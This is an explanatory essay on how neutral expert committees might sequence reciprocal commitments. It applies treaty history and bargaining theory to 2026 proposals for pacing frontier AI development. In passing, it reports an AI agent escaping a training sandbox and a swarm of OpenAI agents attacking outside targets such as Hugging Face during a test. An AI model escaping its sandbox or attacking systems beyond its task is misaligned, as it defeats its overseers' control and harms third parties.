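# Neutral expert committees and the order of reciprocal commitments in international AI governance

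## What does it mean for experts to set the order of reciprocal commitments?

Reciprocal commitments are promises that two or more parties make in return for one another's. Ceasefires, arms reductions and environmental treaties often include them. The parties must agree not only on the promises but also on their sequencing, meaning the order and timing in which they carry them out. Sometimes they reach a first-move deadlock, in which each party would accept the exchange but demands that another act first. One possible way to resolve this is a neutral expert committee, a body whose members know the subject and are acceptable to all sides. The committee proposes an order of steps, judges whether the parties have taken them, or does both.

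AI developers are now in a similar position. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down. But their proposals depend on the other companies joining in and, to some extent, on government regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

There is no settled literature on such committees as a class. Writers on mediation, arbitration and inspection each describe part of what the committees do, so anyone who wants a full account has to infer it from those writings and a few real agreements.

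### Two closed laboratories

Two invented countries, Arvia and Belmark, each run a closed laboratory, and each suspects the other of doing dangerous work there. Each would open its own site to inspectors in return for access to the other's, but each wants the other to go first. Arvia fears that once it has let the inspectors in and Belmark has learned what it wanted to know, Belmark will start finding reasons to delay its own inspection. Belmark has the same fear about Arvia. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, an article in the journal *International Negotiation*, makes the general point that whoever moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and therefore has to trust the other side.

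Now suppose both governments turn to five engineers they are both willing to listen to. The engineers might propose that the two laboratories open on the same morning. These would be parallel steps, which the parties take during the same period so that neither finishes first. Or the engineers might divide the exchange into smaller steps. Arvia opens one building, the inspectors confirm that they got in, and Belmark then has ten days to open one of its own. The inspectors' confirmation is a trigger, an event or finding that makes another party's next step due. Verification is the checking they do, by means both sides agreed on beforehand.

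Dividing the exchange into small steps raises the question of what each step is worth, which has little to do with timing. Belmark's laboratory may be three times the size of Arvia's, so one building may not be a fair return for one building. Robert Keohane, writing in International Organization (1986), distinguished specific reciprocity, in which named partners exchange items of equivalent value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which the accounting is looser, the partner may be a whole group, and norms of obligation matter more. Arvia and Belmark are clearly in a specific exchange, so somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* sets a looser standard, under which the parties must return each other's concessions but not in equal size. It also warns that without a common measure of value, it is hard to tell whether an exchange is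 reciprocal at all. It seems, then, that the engineers cannot propose an order of small steps without also proposing a rate of exchange between them.

### Order, facts and substance

A first-move deadlock is hard for outsiders to distinguish from two other kinds of dispute, because negotiators use much the same words in all three. The deadlock is a dispute over order, in which both sides want the exchange but disagree about who does what when. In a dispute over facts, they disagree about whether someone has taken a step or whether anyone could check it. In a dispute over substance, at least one side does not want the exchange and uses "you first" as a convenient way to decline it.

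States have had a formal procedure for resolving disputes over facts for more than a century. The United Nations *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) describes this procedure, called inquiry, in which states that disagree on a point of fact agree to let a commission investigate it. The Hague Convention of 1907 recommended inquiry only for disputes involving "neither honour nor essential interests", which, read strictly, would exclude most disputes between rival powers. The handbook's own description has no such limit. States have sometimes been slow to use inquiry, though apparently not for lack of qualified people. In 1967 the General Assembly asked for a register of experts whom disputing states could call on for fact-finding. Forty-two states nominated 189 people, but the Secretariat last revised the list in November 1970, and it was still unchanged more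 than twenty years later.

A current example from AI is the conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop its research on more capable models if others do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disputes that companies would agree to this more readily than to stopping alone. A conditional pause obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and Irving argues that companies tend not to act on such evidence. An agreed judge of the facts might ease this difficulty, since the company would be promising to act on the judge's finding and not on its own interpretation of a rival's behavior. The judge would still need evidence good enough to support a finding.

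The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, which were meant to end the war in eastern Ukraine, show how a dispute over substance can look like a dispute over order. Ukraine read the agreements as requiring a ceasefire first, then a Russian withdrawal, Ukrainian control of the border, elections in the Donbas region, and finally a limited devolution of power. In Russia's reading, the elections came before Ukraine regained the border, and comprehensive autonomy for the Russian-backed authorities followed. Allan (2020) argues in *The Minsk Conundrum* that the Western search for a midpoint was wasted effort because the two orders served incompatible aims. Ukraine wanted to restore its sovereignty and Russia wanted to limit it, so attempts at compromise put pressure on Kyiv without visibly changing Russian policy. If so, a committee of constitutional lawyers would probably also have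 failed to resolve the dispute by interleaving the steps.

The two sequences do end in different places, even if a reader might discount the argument because Allan advocates firmer support for Ukraine. One ends in limited devolution and the other in comprehensive autonomy, and rearranging the earlier steps would not turn one into the other.

That suggests a rough test, which is whether both sides would be content with the outcome if they took every step at once. Arvia and Belmark would be, so their quarrel is about order. Kyiv and Moscow could not have agreed on what the outcome should be. The test is hard to apply because a government that does not want an exchange has good reason to pretend that it does. If it also refuses to take steps in parallel, which would remove the complaint about going first, that is some evidence that it does not want the exchange, though it may simply doubt that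 anyone can verify the steps.

A committee of experts is suited to disputes over order and over facts because knowledge bears on both. Engineers can say how long it takes to shut down a plant, which steps depend on which, and whether a camera in the doorway would catch a violation, but they have no special standing to tell a government what it should want. Mediators work under the same limit. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) lists the main parties' openness to trying to negotiate a settlement as the first and most important sign that mediation could work.

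### The jobs a committee can take on

A committee that proposes a timetable does so before any party has acted. It needs to know how long each step takes and what each party will tolerate, and the parties remain free to reject its proposal. The Dawes Committee of 1924, on German reparations, mainly did this kind of work.

Certifying that a step is complete is a different task, which requires access to the site, a definition of "complete" that the parties fixed in advance, and a willingness to tell a government or a company that it has fallen short. A certificate also has no force unless the agreement gives it some. If Arvia and Belmark never wrote down that Belmark's ten days begin when the inspectors sign, the inspectors' signature provides information but does not start the ten days.

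The committee also revises the timetable when a step takes twice as long as anyone expected or a new technology makes the old method of checking useless. This is probably its most delicate job. A committee that can extend a deadline can also excuse a party that is stalling, and the other party will suspect it of doing so. But if the committee can't revise the timetable, an honest delay looks the same as a breach.

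One committee does not have to do all of this. In Northern Ireland, for instance, one body made proposals about paramilitary disarmament and another oversaw the disarmament itself. Separating the roles helps because a committee that certifies steps under its own timetable has an interest in finding that the timetable works. But it also means that the people who understand why the steps are in that order are no longer there when something goes wrong.

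### Mediators, arbitrators, inspectors and panels

A mediator helps consenting parties reach an agreement they can all accept. Mediators usually have wide latitude to propose how the talks should run, but their latitude to propose terms varies. A timetable of commitments falls somewhere between procedure and terms. Certifying whether parties have kept their commitments fits the role much less well. In its guidance, the United Nations advises mediators to minimize public criticism of the parties and to avoid association with punitive measures against them. It also notes that others may be better placed to help carry out an agreement once the parties have signed it. A certifier who followed the advice on criticism would be of little use, because the job includes announcing when a party has not done what it promised.

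A University of London study guide on international courts distinguishes mediation and inquiry, where the parties keep control of the outcome, from arbitration and courts, where they give it up. By this distinction, a committee that only proposes a timetable is more like a mediator than an arbitrator. If the parties agree in advance that its certificates bind them, its role becomes much closer to an arbitrator's.

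An inspectorate collects facts on site and reports them, but has no say in which party must act next. A scientific assessment panel is even further from that role, since it reports on the state of knowledge in a field rather than the conduct of particular parties. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a committee of technical experts with four working groups, on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, its accessibility and its place in sustainable development. None of those topics includes judging whether a named company or government has kept a promise.

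In practice, bodies mix these roles. Even inquiry, as the United Nations handbook describes it, can extend from establishing facts to determining whether a party broke a treaty and suggesting remedies. *The Indus Waters Treaty*, which India and Pakistan concluded in 1960 to divide the use of six rivers, is one of the more careful attempts to keep the roles apart. Each country appoints a commissioner, usually a senior engineer, and the two form a permanent commission. They tour the rivers every five years to establish the facts, and inspect a particular site promptly if either of them asks. Any question about the treaty's meaning, or about a fact that might amount to a breach, goes to the commission first. If the commissioners cannot agree, the question becomes a "difference", and either commissioner can refer it to a Neutral Expert if it falls within a list of specified matters. Anything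 outside that list, or that the expert thinks is outside it, becomes a "dispute". The governments then negotiate, with mediators if they wish, and the dispute can go to a Court of Arbitration if they do not settle it.

Despite the name, the treaty's Neutral Expert is closer to an arbitrator than to the five engineers in the invented example, because the expert's decision is binding. The treaty's layered procedures also did not prevent a deadlock over which one to use. According to a World Bank fact sheet (2018, since updated), Pakistan asked in 2016 for a Court of Arbitration to consider the design of two Indian hydroelectric plants, while India asked for a Neutral Expert to do so. The bank was responsible for making certain appointments but had no power to decide which procedure should come first. It paused both and spent five years looking for a solution that the two governments would accept.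 It did not find one, and in October 2022 it appointed both an expert and a court chairman.

The two proceedings have since made one engineer's technical finding an unusually clear trigger for ending a legal restriction. On 31 August 2026, according to AP's *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*, the court barred India from pouring concrete above specified levels at one of the plants until 90 days after the Neutral Expert rules on the design. AP reported that the expert's ruling was expected in July 2027, almost five years after the expert's appointment. The case file in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* lists ten revisions to the work programme between August 2023 and July 2026.

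### What "neutral" can mean

People who call for a neutral body may mean different things by "neutral", but often they mean that its members have no stake in the outcome. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government", and under the UN guidance, a mediator should have no material interest in the outcome. But a strict rule of this kind shrinks the pool of candidates, especially where the relevant knowledge is inside the parties' own organisations. An engineer who has never worked for Arvia or Belmark may not know what to look for in their laboratories.

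Neutrality can also come from balanced membership. Each of the two commissioners on the Indus commission represents a government, so neither is neutral, but neither government can outvote the other. The commission therefore can't decide anything when the two disagree, which is presumably why the treaty has further stages.

In the loosest sense, an expert is neutral if all sides accept them. The World Bank consulted both governments before it appointed Michel Lino, the present Neutral Expert, and representatives of both signed the terms of the appointment. An acceptable expert can still have opinions. United Nations guidance distinguishes impartiality from neutrality because UN mediators must treat the parties fairly but also have a mandate to uphold certain principles, and may have to tell the parties so. Someone with a known stake might also be acceptable if both sides think the stake gives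 that person a reason to want the deal to hold.

In a first-move deadlock, acceptability seems to be the sense of neutrality a committee needs most, since a party that rejects the committee will not treat its finding as a reason to move. India declared the water treaty in abeyance in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and said the treaty would stay suspended until Pakistan ended its alleged support for terrorism, which Pakistan denies. When the court ruled in August 2026 that the treaty still bound both countries, India's foreign ministry called the court "illegally constituted" and said India had never recognised its authority. The ministry objected to the court's existence, so assurances about its members' independence would not have answered the objection.

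## Who is waiting for whom in AI?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say that competition keeps them from slowing down alone. Some of them want the US government to bind the whole industry, and the government answers that a slowdown would let China take the lead. The parties want different things from one another, so this is not a single deadlock over who moves first, though it can look like one. The test is whether both sides would be content if they took every step at once, and the result differs for each pair.

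### The developers' offers

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

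The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make pacing possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories disagreed about a good deal. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. OpenAI officially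 replied that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing to start immediately. He gave two reasons. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, during what was supposed to be a test.

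Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, continuing access similar to an employee's so they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This requires the other companies' participation and, for legal reasons, some help from government. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

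They do depend on one another, though. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that if they slow more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Even if every American developer agreed to pace itself, then, a country outside the agreement would determine how much they could slow down.

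Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman also promised to admit evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. There was no deadlock over admitting evaluators, since Anthropic went first and OpenAI, its main rival, followed within days.

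### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done alone

Both companies have since made larger sacrifices. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause followed an AI agent's escape from a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor after it did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026).

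On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. He wanted to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and he published OpenAI's scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) quotes him acknowledging that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

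Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Their example was the September pause, which they said put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They wanted shared standards so that the more cautious companies would not fall behind. Constantin noted that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

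The same day, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. This last element would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei also announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

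Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of the company, reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would thus accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to accept it too, which gives a rough idea of how much competition shortens the wait a company will offer. Some of the difference may be caution about an untried rule, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment.

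Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin. The company had also told prospective investors in a filing on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. That filing makes the delay easier to believe because, as the blog concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei cited it as evidence of the company's principles.

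### Where the developers are stuck

The standoff between OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly about the order in which they act, though a dispute over facts underlies it. The leaders of both companies say they want common limits. Each company has gone first where it could do so without too much harm to itself, and neither insists that the other go first. But each would take the larger steps only if the other developers did too. Both would presumably be content if all developers took those steps at once.

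But OpenAI complains that it can't see what its rivals are doing. Irving raised the same difficulty about conditional pauses. A committee that proposed a good timetable but could not inspect the companies would not solve this problem.

The two companies may also agree less than they seem to. Anthropic has specified its waiting periods in days and wants a statute, while OpenAI talks about capability thresholds and a measure with known weaknesses. Neither has said how much slower progress should be. Once someone proposes a number, they could well disagree over substance.

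Others in the industry already disagree openly over substance. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, regards the risks as overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in a reply to Amodei's essay that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone, the Los Angeles Times reported. Changing the order of commitments would not satisfy either of them. Other developers might sign and then comply only on paper. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or Musk's company would find hard to game if they wanted to.

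### The developers and Washington

President Trump rejected the slowdown the day after Amodei proposed it. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He later called the companies' warnings a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and said he would like the companies to take the lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

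The dispute is over substance rather than who goes first, even though the companies are asking for a law and the government is telling them to start without one. Trump does not want the slowdown and has asked for nothing in return for it. Sacks supports companies that slow themselves, but he did not offer to back a law once they had done so. A neutral committee would therefore have no exchange of commitments to put in order.

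Sacks's dare was still a fair test of whether the developers were using the government as an excuse. They have partly passed it, since OpenAI paused and Anthropic delayed without a law requiring it, but each company decided for itself how long was enough.

The government does have to move first on one point. A company can pause alone, but competitors that agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants a waiver. This order comes from the law and has little to do with distrust. The waiver has opponents, including Gomez, who does not want a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules under its protection.

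The government and the companies partly agree on outside checks. On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, companies are to set up internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord is not legally enforceable and does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work.

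Washington's position may change after the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections. A Congress that wanted a law on pacing could bargain with the developers over its terms and timing. Trump still opposes broad restrictions, so Congress would probably have to fight him over any such bargain.

### Whom pacing would benefit

Sacks also warned that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, he would take their proposal as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* develops the charge, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford testing and auditing but young companies can't. It also questions how independent the evaluators are.

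Some people who want regulation are just as suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Amodei replies that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI development because it also reaches companies that won't cooperate. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The rules he proposes target frontier developers, so as worded they would apply first to Anthropic and its largest rivals. That only partly answers The American Conservative, because a challenger would face the same burden just as it became a serious competitor.

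There is also some evidence that the fear is sincere. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks it was reasonable to suspect the leading companies of self-interest. But Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that this suspicion became much harder to sustain in September. By then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned with a warning about the race, and the details of the Hugging Face attack were public.

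Sincerity may matter less than it seems, because a developer that wants limits to protect its own position still wants them and has a reason to keep the bargain. The charge of regulatory capture is a good argument against letting Anthropic or OpenAI write the limits or judge who has kept them, but it doesn't show that their standoff with each other is fake.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The leaders also planned to meet again that month in Shenzhen. Such a channel is easy to agree on because both governments open it together and neither gives up any capability.

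The pace of development is a much harder subject. Trump says the United States leads and wants to keep its lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. The newspaper does not formally speak for the government, but its response hardly suggests that China would accept the plan if the Americans went first.

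The case against any deal is that American restraint would let China catch up. Amodei concedes part of this when he limits the slowdown to the size of the American lead. Wagman accepts that the two governments will not trust each other and proposes a deal that does not depend on trust. The governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which development steps would slow or stop when those signs appeared. Wagman writes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each government is better off complying.

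Her reply works if each government would like restraint and fears only that the other will cheat. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that distinguishes this situation from similar ones. Two players race, and the result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize. In the outcome called Trust, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will exploit it. In Preemption, both prefer to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

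Trust is the only first-move deadlock. Trump's public statements fit Preemption better, because a president who thinks the winner takes everything and the danger is a hoax would gain little from proof that China had slowed down. Experts might persuade a government that the danger is real, but that would be a risk assessment, and a timetable would be useless until the government accepted it. The columnist thinks Amodei's plan assumes Subversion, because it combines an American slowdown with measures to keep China from catching up.

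Export controls on advanced chips are the most important of those measures. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* explains that Amodei wants tighter controls so that American companies can slow down and stay ahead. In November he called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". This is consistent if the purpose is to buy time, but it rules out relaxing the controls, which may be the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in return. Even if both countries slowed down at the same time, leaving the controls in place would preserve both the American advantage and China's grievance. The dispute over chips is therefore about substance, and better sequencing would help only if the controls became part of the exchange. Based on the model, the columnist also suggests that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more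 afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid.

Smaller agreements between the two countries look more promising. The Los Angeles Times reported four that Amodei had ranked by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Both governments would probably accept that if it took effect everywhere at once, but they would still need a way to check compliance. A joint system for testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles. The New Indian Express's columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data center training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Even if both governments wanted the limit, they would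 have a serious dispute over whether it was being followed.

The hardest agreement on the list is full pacing, or even a pause. In his November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. That reason would be much weaker if those states stopped too, but his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, would still apply. Thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party.

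## Why does each side insist that the other go first, and what can a committee change?

A party may reasonably refuse to go first even when both sides want the exchange. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargain needs promises whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat, and that people often cannot make a promise convincing. His example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him but will have little reason to keep quiet once free, so they may fail to arrange a release that both want.

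Arvia and Belmark, the two invented countries with closed laboratories, face the same difficulty. In a small game Schelling built to illustrate this, changing who goes first makes no difference because the second mover always has an incentive to cheat.

Parties have reasons to wait besides the fear of being cheated. Schelling also noted that whoever proposes a bargain may seem eager for it, which weakens that party's bargaining position. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement becomes easier to enforce, but states also have an incentive to bargain harder and delay, presumably because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Smaller steps help with the fear of being cheated, and a proposal from outside helps with the fear of looking eager, but neither does much about a party that is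 holding out for better terms.

### Distrust without bad intentions

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states go to war when some settlement would leave both better off. One reason he gives is the commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot make a credible promise because it will later gain by breaking it. In his models of this problem, each state understands the other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. The distrust comes entirely from what each will be able to do later, so knowing each other better would not remove it.

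A rising power is the clearest case. In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90% of this one, so the prize is worth 10 over time. One state has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 40% chance from next year on, and it would suffer damage worth 2 in a war. Fighting now is worth 70% of 10, minus 2, or 5. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most all of this year's prize. From next year, the rival will be strong enough to leave it only 0.2 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting, so waiting is worth at most 2.8. A permanent 70–30 split would be better than war for both states, but the rival can't bind itself to respect that split once it is stronger, so the declining state attacks.

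What the parties are bargaining over can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give up tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Powell (2006) traces all of Fearon's commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. The developers' problem looks similar when a pause would let a rival take a commanding lead, since a rival that far ahead would have less need to keep its side of the bargain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with an extreme version, in which the United States has AI powerful enough to overpower other countries and needs a way to assure them that it won't.

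Fearon's own work suggests that smaller concessions should help if sudden shifts are the problem. In a formal model of the territorial problem, he found that war is possible only when the smallest feasible transfer of land greatly increases one side's chances of winning. That cause of war disappears if the states can divide the land finely enough and keep adjusting the division.

### Ten buildings instead of one laboratory

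Schelling describes a simpler way to divide a promise. Two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and each is tempted to keep the money once the other has paid. If they split the million into a series of small contributions, each can test the other while risking only one contribution at a time.

To see how much this can help, suppose that opening its whole laboratory would do Arvia 10 units of harm, through lost secrets and disrupted work, and give Belmark 15 units of benefit. If the same is true in the other direction, a completed exchange leaves each country 5 units better off. If Arvia goes first and Belmark reciprocates with probability *p*, Arvia's expected gain is 15*p* − 10, which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. So Arvia could be right to refuse even if it thinks Belmark is more likely than not to keep its word.

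Now let each laboratory consist of ten equal buildings, each costing 1 to open and worth 1.5 to the other side. Arvia opens one and stops if Belmark does not follow. Assume for the moment that a partner who reciprocates once will finish. Arvia then risks 1 for the chance to gain 5, so it should go ahead if 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/6. A government that thinks the other side will probably cheat could still reasonably open the first building. With *n* equal steps the required probability is 2/(*n* + 2), so four steps would need 1/3 and a hundred would need about 2%.

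None of this works if a single step can be fatal. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A promise to cooperate only as long as the other does protects neither of them, because the first betrayal is fatal. In AI, a delay is easy to divide into weeks, but a transfer of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, is not, because the recipient keeps a working copy whatever happens next. A committee would therefore need to look for steps that are small and either reversible or at least survivable.

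The psychologist Charles Osgood thought a government could begin such a series without any agreement. He wrote about the Cold War in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959) and later developed a strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* summarises it, one side announces a small conciliatory move and makes it unilaterally, then makes larger ones if the other side responds in kind. Osgood told a Harvard meeting in 1961 that every move in the Cold War brought a matching reaction from the other side, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He hoped the same habit could help reduce the danger.

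The analogy between arming and disarming is weaker than it looks. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, quotes Mulford Sibley, who agreed that the arms race was a series of unilateral acts but thought it an open question whether unilateral steps toward peace could be as effective. They may be less effective because they put less pressure on the other side to respond. When a rival builds a missile, a country is in more danger until it responds, but if the rival scraps one, the country is safer even if it does nothing.

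Osgood's approach describes how Anthropic and OpenAI came to promise access to embedded evaluators. But a side that chooses its own concessions will tend to start with those it minds least, and the other side may not think those concessions deserve a reply. A committee could address this by stating what would count as an adequate response before either side moves.

### How fast the stakes should rise

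Economists have studied gradual exchange under the name "starting small". *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a game in which one player decides in each period how much to entrust to another. The second player can cooperate, which benefits both in proportion to the amount entrusted, or betray the first, which ends the game. Only the second player knows how much a betrayal would bring. In the outcome Hua and Watson derive, the first player entrusts little at first, then gradually more until the amount reaches its maximum. Cooperation can start no matter how likely the second player is to be a bad partner. *Starting Small and Commitment*, which models a partnership where each side is uncertain about the other, finds the same for partners who are in fact trustworthy.

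A partner that means to cheat will behave well and wait while the stakes are low if it expects them to be much higher soon. So a quick series of easy successes may be weak evidence that the other side will take the hard steps.

This is also the weak point in the figure of 1/6. A Belmark that intends to cheat still gains by reciprocating at first, because it gives up 1 by opening a building and gets 1.5 when Arvia opens another. By opening its first building, Arvia would detect a partner that never meant to open anything, but not one that plans to reciprocate for a while and then cheat.

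### The last building

The patient cheat does best by waiting until the end. By then Belmark has gained 15 from seeing all ten of Arvia's buildings and lost 9 by opening nine of its own. Opening the tenth would lose it another 1 and gain it nothing, so it ends with 6 if it keeps that building shut, instead of 5.

Arvia can foresee this. If it opens its tenth building and gets nothing back, it ends with 3.5, but if it stops after nine rounds, it ends with 4.5, so it stops after nine. That makes the ninth round the last, so Belmark gains by withholding its ninth building, which gives Arvia a reason to stop after eight. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two perfectly calculating governments would never open the first building.

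People in experiments do better than this. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs of strangers play a two-round game in which each player could keep some tokens or pass them to the other, which tripled them. In most sessions nobody met the same partner twice, so a player who cheated in the second round didn't have to fear retaliation. In an earlier version, a computer divided the stakes between the rounds at random, and pairs earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. When players could propose the division themselves, they moved toward that same division.

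Andreoni and colleagues' explanation is that some people will cooperate if they think their partner probably will too, and a small first round helps them find one another. Putting too much into the second round undermines this, because cooperating in the first then risks too little to reveal much, and cheating in the second becomes more tempting. Governments and companies may have less of this willingness to cooperate than people in a laboratory, and they certainly have more advisers whose job is to notice the last-step problem.

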